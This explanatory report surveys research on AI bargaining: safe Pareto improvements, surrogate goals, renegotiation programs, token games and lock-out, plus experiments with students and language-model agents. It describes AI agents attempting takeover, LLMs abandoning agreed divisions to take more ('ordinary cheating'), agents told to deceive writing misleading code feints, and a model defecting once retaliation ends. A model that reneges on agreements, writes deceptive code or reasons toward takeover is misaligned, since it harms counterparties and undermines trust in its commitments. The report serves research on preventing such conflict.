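The two kinds of threat have to cost B nearly the same. If calculating pi cost B only 1 unit, B would average 13.7 and would have a reason to make more threats or larger demands. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk asks that the successor be equally likely to give in to either kind of threat when their costs to the threatener are nearly equal. Making the surrogate threat slightly less costly can compensate B for the risk that the surrogate goal isn't real.

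B needs good evidence that the successor really cares about pi. If the successor were only pretending, it would refuse every threat involving pi, and B would go back to threatening the data centre. A narrower policy of responding to both threats in the same way would have the same effect without giving the successor a new goal, but B would have to verify that policy too.

### Proposing a better outcome after a clash

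A *renegotiation program* keeps an agent's original program and adds a step that matters only if the agents' demands clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, A and B negotiate over what values to give a successor, and each will attempt to take over if they fail to agree. A's original program demands a 50% share of the values. B's demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

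If both agents use renegotiation programs, the negotiation goes as follows:

1. Each program checks whether the other is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, the first program does what it would originally have done.
2. If both are, they work out what the two original programs would do against each other. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%.
3. Because these demands clash, each program proposes a less harmful outcome. Here both propose that the agents attempt to take over without any doomsday device.
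4. If the proposals match, the agents carry them out. If they don't, the original outcome stands.

A and B still fight, but they no longer destroy everything. They only had to agree that a fight is better without a doomsday device, and could still disagree about how to divide the successor's values fairly.

More ambitiously, agents could simulate a war and honour the result, as the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two sides that would go to war over territory but could instead hold a lottery, with odds that match each side's chance of winning the war. The reciprocal agents in the previous section, which split the resource evenly after a clash, were in effect running a very ambitious renegotiation program.

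Renegotiation also makes a verification delay less dangerous. If two agents both commit to demanding 60 before finishing their checks, their demands will clash. They can still avoid the damage if both included the renegotiation step in their commitments and both finish checking before the conflict starts.

### Token games

Surrogate goals and special instructions to delegates both require an agent to prove what another mind values. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for commitments that are easier to check because others can tell whether the agent kept them by watching what it did. For example, others can see whether an agent kept a promise not to send a navy, but not whether it kept a promise to treat a diplomatic quarrel as seriously as a war.

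A broken promise can lead to punishment by a court or loss of reputation only if someone can detect the breach. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore think this kind of verifiability is close to necessary for any outside enforcement. It also lets the interested parties bargain for themselves, which matters when the decisions happen in human minds that nobody can inspect.

Their main device is a *token game*. The players first agree on what they will do after each possible result of a harmless game. They then play it, for example by writing their choices on slips of paper and revealing them at the same time, and carry out the actions agreed for that result.

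*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken with an extra option. Each player can dare or swerve, and Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede by default. But the two payoffs total 8 if Player 2 concedes and at most 6 otherwise, so both players can gain from a concession if Player 1 can pay Player 2. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

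| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What happens after the token game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both really dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

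Every token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change anyone's incentives, so the players should choose as they would have in the original game. In the symmetric equilibrium, for example, each player dares one time in six in both games, but the average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

When both players dare in the token game, they still have a real collision five times in twelve. The agreement keeps these collisions because replacing them with something harmless would make daring safer than before, and the players might do it more often. Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions could treat a harmless clash as a war because they had instructions to do so. The players in the token game care about their actual payoffs, so a clash has to lower those payoffs to deter them from daring.

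An observer can check afterwards whether Player 2 conceded and whether Player 1 paid. The players can also use cryptography to prove that they made the random draw fairly. Something still has to enforce the agreement, since a player who does badly in the token game will want to ignore it.

### When a token game can help

Chicken with the extra option is a favourable case because by default the players always leave some value unclaimed. In the 60/40 game, they do so only when they clash. The other three outcomes divide all 100 units, so neither agent can get more without the other getting less. A token game would have to leave payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged. But the only rescaling that does this also leaves 0 unchanged, so the token game can't raise the payoffs from a clash, even if the agents can pay each other.

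The 2026 paper gives the exact conditions under which a token game with payments can help. It can help if none of the outcomes the players might reach by default has the highest possible total payoff. If some of them do, it can help only when one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and a different payoff is also possible for that player.

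A lopsided game can meet this condition. Suppose that in ordinary Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 by daring when Player 2 swerves, while Player 2 gets only 5 when the roles are reversed. The outcome where Player 1 dares and Player 2 swerves then has the highest total payoff and is also Player 1's best. A token game can raise Player 1's payoff from −9 to −6 when both dare, and by smaller amounts when Player 1 swerves, while Player 2 gains nothing.

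Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players commit to destroying some of their own payoff. This ability makes improvements possible in some games, because one player can gain from an outcome while the other destroys the extra payoff it would have received. But if a two-player game has no improvement without this ability, adding it can't benefit both players.

In the 60/40 game, A and B could use an outsider to avoid destroying the resource. They agree to play a token version of the game and, if both choose 60, to split the 100 units evenly and then give them all to whoever holds a certain security. Each ends up with nothing, as it would have after a real conflict, but the resource is not destroyed.

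Before playing, A and B sell the security. A buyer who expects a clash 4% of the time should pay up to 4 units for it. At that price, A and B each get 2 units, which raises their average from 48 to 50. These 2 units don't affect their incentives because they are the same in every outcome.

A and B must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could use them to make a clash more likely and so raise the price. The buyer must have no influence on how A and B play, and they mustn't learn the price until they have played, because it would reveal what the buyer expects them to do. Under mild assumptions about the buyer, this method works for nearly every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. But the buyer has to be able to collect, which could be difficult if A and B are far more powerful than anyone else.

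The earlier paper has a different solution for games like this one. If both agents can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can agree to replace any wasteful result with a better one. An improvement then exists whenever the default might be wasteful, as in the 60/40 game. But to prove what it would have done, an agent must again let others see how it makes decisions.

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Token games with payments or with destroyed payoffs improved substantially more of these games than plain token games did, and also did substantially better than changing the delegates' values or agreeing on a single outcome in advance. Payments added far more to token games than to the other methods.

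Each method made improvements between 11.3% and 53.4% more common under the stronger assumption that players avoid any option that some random mix of their other options always beats. These rates are for games with random payoffs, but disputes between AI agents may look more like the 60/40 game, where payments don't help.

### A minimum that neither agent has to negotiate

Renegotiation fails if the agents propose different improvements. Suppose A and B would both rather hold a lottery than go to war, but A wants a 70% chance of winning and B insists on even odds. Their proposals don't match, so they go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem, and it resembles the bargaining problem that the improvement was supposed to solve.

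DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program lists the outcomes it would accept after a clash. If these sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that the agents can't improve on by switching to another outcome in it. Agents no longer have to propose exactly the same outcome.

They then show that, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to include enough in its set to guarantee both agents a minimum. An agent's minimum is the least it could get in any efficient outcome, which is what it gets by conceding completely. In the 60/40 game this is 40 units each. In their own example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each principal values its favourite slot at 3 and the other's favourite at 1. A third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth nothing. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite, the assistants can still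 fall back on the third slot.

A has little reason to leave this fallback out. If A and B would otherwise have clashed, A gets 40 instead of nothing. B gets 40 too, which is no more than B would have got by accepting A's demand, so B gains nothing by refusing. Because the programs can read each other before choosing their sets, A can leave the fallback out when B would have agreed to something better for A.

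The guarantee is weaker when agents can demand everything. In a version of Nash's demand game where each agent loses 50 units in a conflict, an agent that concedes fully gets 0. With the guarantee, each agent avoids the 50-unit loss, but they may still waste the entire resource. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no higher minimum can be guaranteed in general, because some agents will have beliefs that make them unwilling to offer more.

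What makes this result unusual is that it doesn't require the agents to predict each other correctly or to be in equilibrium. A can be wrongly convinced that B will give way and still prefer to include the fallback. Mismatched expectations were the main weakness in the arguments that capable agents will avoid conflict. But the result does need several other assumptions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
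- Each program can read the other exactly, including how it would have responded to a different program.
- Both agents know all the payoffs.
- An agent that is indifferent between two programs picks the one that accepts more outcomes.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for both, the rule for choosing from it doesn't make either agent worse off.
- Each agent is certain that the other won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

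The first assumption rules out a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in unpublished work the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on that assumption, but says this needs a more careful check.

The last assumption may be the most doubtful. The organisation defends it by supposing that A offers the fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against agents that renegotiate. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so doing so would defeat its own purpose. But B might have refused to renegotiate at all, and it might not base its demand on a full reading of A's program. It might use a cruder rule, such as demanding more from any agent that renegotiates.

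The 2024 algorithm also has a flaw, because it offers the fallback to every agent that uses the same kind of renegotiation. In the 60/40 game, if a clash gives each agent 40 units, demanding 60 carries no risk. An agent facing a demand of 60 gets 40 whatever it does, and an agent facing a demand of 40 gets 60 by demanding 60, instead of 50 by demanding 40. Both agents would therefore demand 60 every time and average 40 units, compared with 48 without the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but it hasn't confirmed this formally.

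Agreeing on which improvement to choose may also be harder for some kinds of improvement than for others. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games, players' disagreements tended to be easier to resolve when the improvements changed the delegates' values. Payments made the disagreements harder to resolve because players could use payments to shift the gains from one to the other.

### Whether the option raises demands

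An agent can follow the rules of a renegotiation program and still ask for more from the start because it expects conflict to do little damage. Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take less care. If B suspects A of doing this, B may refuse to take part.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that B might insist on. Under *participation independence*, A makes the same demand as it would if B refused to take part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, A makes the same demand as it would if it had known from the start that B would refuse.

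An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose again that each agent loses 50 units in a conflict. A expects B to take part, so it demands 60 one time in five, and it will stick to this even if B refuses. If A had known that B would refuse, it would have demanded 60 only one time in ten. If B refuses and demands 60 one time in ten, the safety net doubles the rate of conflict from 1% to 2% of encounters, and each agent still loses the full 50 units when conflict occurs.

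It isn't clear whether agents need to meet the second condition. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, the first condition is enough, given the assumptions about beliefs. But the first is hard to verify, because B has to know what A would have demanded in a situation that never arose. Surrogate goals might make this easier. If A gives its successor a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to that successor, B may only have to verify the change in goals.

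It would then matter a great deal whether the demand is chosen before or after the successor has the surrogate goal. A successor that already has the goal when it chooses a demand could lose from the threats that the demand might provoke. But if A chooses the demand first, knowing that any threats will be directed at a goal A doesn't share, A can be reckless and lose nothing itself.

### Better than the default, but not necessarily best

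Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem with the theory. An improvement that beats the default may not be the agent's best option. Aliceland's parliament does better if both commissions leave their armies at home than if both decide freely. But if it is confident that Bobbesia will give way, it might expect to do even better by ordering its commission to bring an army and demand the desert.

The 2024 paper tries to close this gap by starting from any program an agent might want to use. If Aliceland's favourite program is an unconditional demand for the desert, Aliceland can add a renegotiation step to it. Each agent then compares its preferred program with a version that makes a clash less harmful. This answer depends on the paper's assumptions, including the one about punishment.

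Oesterheld has also discussed having an agent adopt a surrogate goal before it considers other commitments. An agent that has already bound itself to a demand can no longer do this.

### How early commitments can rule it out

The commitment at the start of the 60/40 example could block all of these methods. Suppose A has bound its successor to demand 60 and to fight over it, with no exception for an opponent that offers a less destructive form of conflict. B's renegotiation program will detect that A's program doesn't renegotiate and revert to its original demand. A might have willingly added the exception if it had thought of it a few minutes earlier, before committing.

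The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this *lock-out*, and worries that people, as well as AIs, could cause it. In its example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The developers could have added an exception letting the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't reach any human. Agents might also still be able to use an improvement but remove the other side's reason to accept it, for instance by raising their demands too early.

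In reply to a reader of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said that powerful AIs will probably work all this out for themselves. But it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining may not come automatically with other abilities. It also noted that an early mistake could be permanent.

It therefore proposes to compile a list of mistakes that rule out safe Pareto improvements, so that developers can avoid them where this is easy. It also warns that interventions against lock-out could backfire, for example by making AIs delay commitments that would have supported an improvement. Even if nobody rules out an improvement, the agents may not adopt one before the first serious conflict.

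## What people and AI agents do when they can commit

How much agents need these remedies depends on what they do when each can lock in a demand without seeing the other's. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, both bargainers demand everything, while the more optimistic writers on AI expect capable agents to settle near an even split. Experiments with people and with AI agents can test parts of this disagreement.

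### Dividing 12 euros

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of students in Jena, Germany, bargained over 12 euros. One student, the proposer, suggested a division in whole euros, and the other, the responder, accepted or refused it. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so a deal gave the pair 10 euros more in total.

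The 288 participants were split equally between three versions of the game:

- **Ultimatum.** The responder set the smallest amount they would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing it.
- **Unilateral commitment.** The responder announced a minimum before the offer and could not go below it.
- **Simultaneous commitment.** Both students committed to a minimum share at the same time, and only then saw the other's. If the two minimums came to more than 12 euros, no deal was possible.

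The third version resembles the case of the two AIs with their 60% successors. The commitments always held, nobody could withdraw them, and each student learned of the other's commitment too late to adjust. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds, met a new opponent every time, and saw after each round what both had done.

If players are selfish, the proposer in the ultimatum version should offer nothing. In the unilateral version, the responder should commit to demanding 10 euros, leaving the proposer the 2 euros they would have had anyway. The simultaneous version has many equilibria, but the proposer can wait for the responder's minimum and offer exactly that, which never pays less than committing. Chlaß and Miettinen therefore predicted that proposers would not commit and that responders would again demand 10 euros.

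No responder demanded 10 euros in either version. Most asked for about half, and by the last rounds of the simultaneous version, almost all commitments by proposers and responders were for 5 or 6 euros. (Chlaß and Miettinen report an average commitment of 6.4 euros, but their method treats a commitment of 6 as lying between 6 and 7, so the true average was probably nearer 6.) In the unilateral version, about a fifth of commitments were for 7 euros or more.

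| Version | Predicted payoffs in euros (proposer, responder) | Estimated payoffs by the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | 12, 0 | 5.9, 3.6 |
| Unilateral commitment | 2, 10 | 5.7, 5.9 |
| Simultaneous commitment | 2, 10 | 6.1, 6.0 |

The last column comes from regressions, which is why its bottom row adds up to slightly more than 12. Responders gained a lot from being able to commit, but they only caught up with proposers. (The paper's conclusion says that responders earned more than proposers in the unilateral version, but its own results show no significant difference.)

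In late rounds, nearly every pair reached a deal in both commitment versions. Deals were 21 to 26 percentage points less likely in the ultimatum version. Being able to lock in a demand therefore made conflict rarer, even when neither side could see the other's demand as it was locked in.

This counts against the prediction that bargainers will make extreme demands, but the students needed practice. In the simultaneous version, the rate of agreement rose by about two percentage points a round as students saw what others had demanded and adjusted. Two AIs that each bind a successor only once would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

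The students also faced a mild form of the problem that led Kokotajlo's two AIs to war. An equal split of the 12 euros gives each side 6. An equal split of the 10 euros that a deal adds gives the proposer 7 and the responder 5. A proposer who held the second view and a responder who held the first would together have demanded 13 euros. By the final round, proposers' and responders' commitments did not differ detectably, so the students had largely settled on one idea of a fair split.

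### Why the students held back

Responders' commitments in the unilateral version couldn't collide with another commitment, so fear of a collision can't explain why they asked for so little. They may have been afraid of refusal. A proposer who faced a demand for 9 euros would get 3 by agreeing and 2 by refusing, so punishing the responder would cost only one euro.

A simple dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't fit the results well either. Proposers in the ultimatum version had much the same advantage and used it more aggressively. Seven of them tried to keep 10 euros or more, on 39 occasions in total. Chlaß and Miettinen favour two other explanations. One is reciprocity, in which people are kinder to someone who has left them good options. The other is a concern for equal opportunity, which makes people who can restrict another person's choices feel they should not take full advantage of that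 power. Participants' answers to a questionnaire on moral reasoning after the game gave the second explanation some support.

Both explanations rely on human attitudes that an AI agent might not share. The stakes were also low, with median earnings of 11 euros. Finally, money has an obvious halfway point, which a dispute over a successor's values may lack.

The experiment also leaves Ellingsen and Miettinen's bleakest result untested, because that result depends on commitments that might fail. The students' never did.

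### When people know what the other side has done

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and co-authors, in which responders chose both a minimum and a cost of backing down from it. If a responder sets a minimum of 6 euros and a cost of 4, the commitment is only partial, because accepting an offer of 5 would still leave the responder with 1 euro. With a cost of 6 or more, the commitment is full, and the responder would refuse anything below the minimum. Proposers conceded more to full commitments, but many responders chose partial ones.

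In that experiment, proposers could commit too, and the experimenters varied whether responders learned of this commitment before making their own. Learning of it made no difference to what responders committed to. Faster verification may therefore fail to prevent collisions, because it works only if an agent that learns of a high demand gives way to it. But these responders could choose a low cost of backing down, so they had less reason to worry about a collision than agents whose commitments are final. In the Jena experiment, where commitments were final, responders asked for about a third of a euro less when proposers could commit as well.

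An older experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), which resembles sending a successor to bargain, let participants in an ultimatum game act through delegates whose incentives the other side could see. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, using a delegate helped whichever side did so, proposer or responder. This supports Schelling's claim that a visible commitment wins a larger share. But the design didn't let both sides commit at the same time, so it can't show how often delegates' commitments would conflict.

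### Demands from language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 games, including Nash's demand game and two versions of Chicken. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see everything that had happened so far.

The models made moderate demands. In the demand games, Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% of the total, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played one another, average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51%. If two agents each demand 41%, neither gets the remaining 18% under Nash's rule.

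The published figures suggest that the models were cautious in Chicken too. Affonso measured risk-taking across four games, two of them versions of Chicken, and 20 of the 25 models scored below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If two agents each demanded 60 less than 9% of the time in the 60/40 game, both would demand it in fewer than 1% of encounters. But an opponent could exploit their caution by always demanding 60.

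In a sample exchange from *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two models dividing a dollar over several rounds raise their demands until they exceed the total. They start by asking for 40 and 50 cents, which leaves 10 cents unclaimed. In the next round, one model raises its demand to 45 cents, reasoning that it can get more without going over the total. The other asks for 75 cents, bringing the combined demands to $1.20. This single exchange doesn't show how often such clashes happen.

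Affonso's results also suggest that agents could have trouble predicting one another. The models' rates of cooperation in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% and changed sharply between versions. The rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's smaller models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. An agent that had dealt with one version of a model for a year could therefore be badly wrong about how the next version would behave. A model's rate of cooperation was also little help in predicting how much it would demand in bargaining.

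Cooperation in early rounds did not reliably predict later cooperation. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round of the ten-round games and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Leskelä doubts reputation as a safeguard because of similar behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

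None of these models could make binding commitments, and the most advanced ones played only against fixed strategies, once per pairing. The study therefore describes how models tend to play simple games when no player can commit. It can't show whether two of the most advanced models would commit to incompatible demands.

Some experiments with simultaneous choices rule out conflict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents in separate sessions bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids, so the whole resource is divided no matter how high the bids are.

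### Models that talk first and then choose

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes a harsher test. Two language models buy materials such as wood and stone from a shared supply. Each has private projects that earn points for particular combinations, such as 50 points for three units of wood and two of stone. The agents can exchange up to five messages each, then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined requests for any material exceed the supply, both get nothing that round.

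The experiment covered 720 four-round games, played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in every pairing. The agents overdrew the supply in 15.7% of rounds. Yao and colleagues also ran a smaller set of games without messages, in which each model played against itself. The table compares these with the games in which a model could exchange messages with a copy of itself. The first column gives the most the two agents could earn together, as a share of what they would earn if each had the whole supply to itself.

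| How compatible the agents' goals are | Rounds overdrawn without messages | Rounds overdrawn with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 80% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Without messages, the agents choose without knowing each other's choices, much as two agents do when verification takes the whole negotiation. These agents failed in nearly four rounds out of five when their goals conflicted most. The Jena students also chose without knowing each other's choices, but they ended up with almost no failures.

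The agents overdrew in 38.5% of rounds even when both could have had everything they wanted, so greed can't be the whole explanation. The students dividing 12 euros had an obvious share to ask for, 6 euros each, but an agent in this game doesn't, because it doesn't know what the other agent needs and there may be several good ways to divide the supply. Disputes between powerful AIs could easily be more like this game than like dividing a sum of money.

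Talking helped a great deal, but the agents often didn't do what they had said they would. An AI judge that read the transcripts found an abandoned agreement in 17.1% of all rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds that the agents overdrew. These rates are rough, because the judge agreed only moderately well with human readers on a sample of 40 rounds.

Yao and colleagues saw two common patterns in the overdrawn rounds. Sometimes the agent that had suggested a division seemed to forget it and worked out a new purchase from scratch in its private notes, which looks more like incompetence than cheating. At other times an agent proposed a plan, the other accepted, and the proposer then switched to a purchase that would earn it more. This looks like ordinary cheating. The judge found threatening language in only 2.4% of rounds.

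In another 120 games, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects from the start. They overdrew in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, but abandoned agreements nearly as often as before (13.8% of rounds, compared with 14.8%). Knowing what the other agent wants apparently doesn't help much in predicting whether it will keep an agreement.

A binding commitment to the agreed division would prevent both kinds of lapse if the agents made it while they still remembered the agreement. An agent that misremembered the division when writing the commitment would lock in its mistake. These agents could at least recover after overdrawing. They almost never submitted the same pair of purchases again, and they earned points in 83.3% of the rounds that followed a failure.

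One result seems at odds with the idea that copies of the same AI would avoid collisions more easily. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overdrew in 30.0% of rounds against itself and GPT-5 mini in 22.7%, but the two overdrew in only 10.6% when playing each other. Every mixed pair overdrew less often than either of its members did against its own copy. Two agents that think alike may both reach for the same material. The argument for copies assumed that each knows it faces a copy and can reason from that, and that the game has a natural even split. Without a natural split here, similar thinking may have caused more collisions than it prevented.

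### Learning agents with a shared commitment device

Promises in that experiment had no force. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, gave agents a way to make them binding. These were not language models but simpler agents that learned by trial and error to increase their own rewards. Each step of a game had three stages:

1. Each agent announced what it proposed to do.
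2. Each agent saw all the proposals and decided whether to commit to them.
3. If every agent committed, all of them had to carry out their proposals. If any agent declined, none was bound, and each chose freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time. When no joint commitment formed, they defected. Agents trained by a standard method without the commitment device learned to defect.

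In a second game, if either agent gave way to the other, it lost 1 point and the other gained 2. Otherwise both got nothing. No single step could benefit both agents, but by taking turns each could gain an average of half a point per step. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several steps at a time. In a third game, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals to contribute to a common fund.

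So self-interested agents can learn to use commitment in a way that benefits everyone, without anyone writing the agreement for them. But in some versions, including the one with the common fund, Zhu and colleagues added a training penalty for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than if they had all acted independently. The penalty helped the agents find good agreements, but it also made them a little less selfish than the agents in the theory.

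The device could not have left both agents committed to incompatible demands of 60%, because neither could bind itself alone. If A and B both proposed to demand 60%, each would see the other's proposal while still free to decline. The experiment therefore shows that agents will use a safe device when it is the only one available, but it doesn't show which device they would choose if they could also commit to a demand by themselves.

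### Models that read each other's programs

Conditional commitments depend on an agent's ability to read what the other has committed to. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this ability on 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Programs that act at random were harder to classify.

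In the earlier example of two reciprocal agents in the 60/40 game, the reciprocal rule was worthwhile only if the check worked at least 80% of the time. That threshold is only loosely comparable to the test's error rate of one in eight, because a wrong reading can do more harm than a check that fails to finish. Still, that error rate seems uncomfortably high for agents that will fight if they misread each other. The test was also easier than real bargaining, where A has to predict how B's program will act against A's program, whose behavior may in turn depend on B's.

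In the same study, pairs of agents then wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them over ten rounds. Both agents ran on the language model Kimi K2, but their instructions could differ. Some were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it was useful. The programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

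The agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote *feints*, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead a reader. They didn't do substantially better than their opponents. Still, an agent that can write misleading code could make a false commitment look genuine.

The programs also read each other's code less as the games went on. After the first round, the agents relied more on what had happened earlier, which makes sense in a repeated game but would not help two strangers who bargain once.

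Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution, in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could be stable, and so could a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both. They did not study bargaining, so their results can't show what division these agents would settle on.

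Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model rewrite two agents' programs in turn, each in response to the other. The agents soon reached the best outcome in three simple games, but their results were unstable in a harder game about gathering food on a grid. In the simple games, both agents wanted the same thing, so neither gained by committing to a large demand. And because only one program changed at a time, the agents could not commit to incompatible plans at the same time.

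### The delay that nobody varied

None of these experiments with AI agents varies the verification delay. They fix when each side learns the other's choice, usually at one extreme or the other.

| Experiment | What becomes binding | When the other side learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chlaß and Miettinen, simultaneous version | A minimum share | After both have committed |
| Yao and colleagues | A purchase | After both have submitted theirs |
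| Zhu and colleagues | A joint plan | Before anyone is bound |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | A program for one round | The rival program can read it at once, but the model that writes the rival program sees only the previous round's version |
| Lin and colleagues | A program, until its next turn to change | Before writing a reply |

The fourth design comes closest to a verification delay, because a model has to plan against code that its opponent may already have replaced. But the lag is always one round, and the programs themselves can still react to the current code.

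A direct test could adapt the 100-minute example by having two language models play the 60/40 game over 100 turns. Each model would get one chance, at a random turn, to lock in a demand for 60, and the experimenter would vary how many turns passed before the other model found out. If the models behaved like the agents in the equilibrium calculation, conflict would peak at a delay of about 11 turns. If they rushed to commit regardless of the delay, conflict would keep rising as the delay grew.

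The Center on Long-Term Risk is planning evaluations of a different weakness. It wants to know when models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to think of such improvements when they would help. In April 2026 the organisation reported, from anecdotal evidence, that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material, though they could help with some conceptual tasks. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and it is unsure how much the behaviour of today's models will reveal about later ones.
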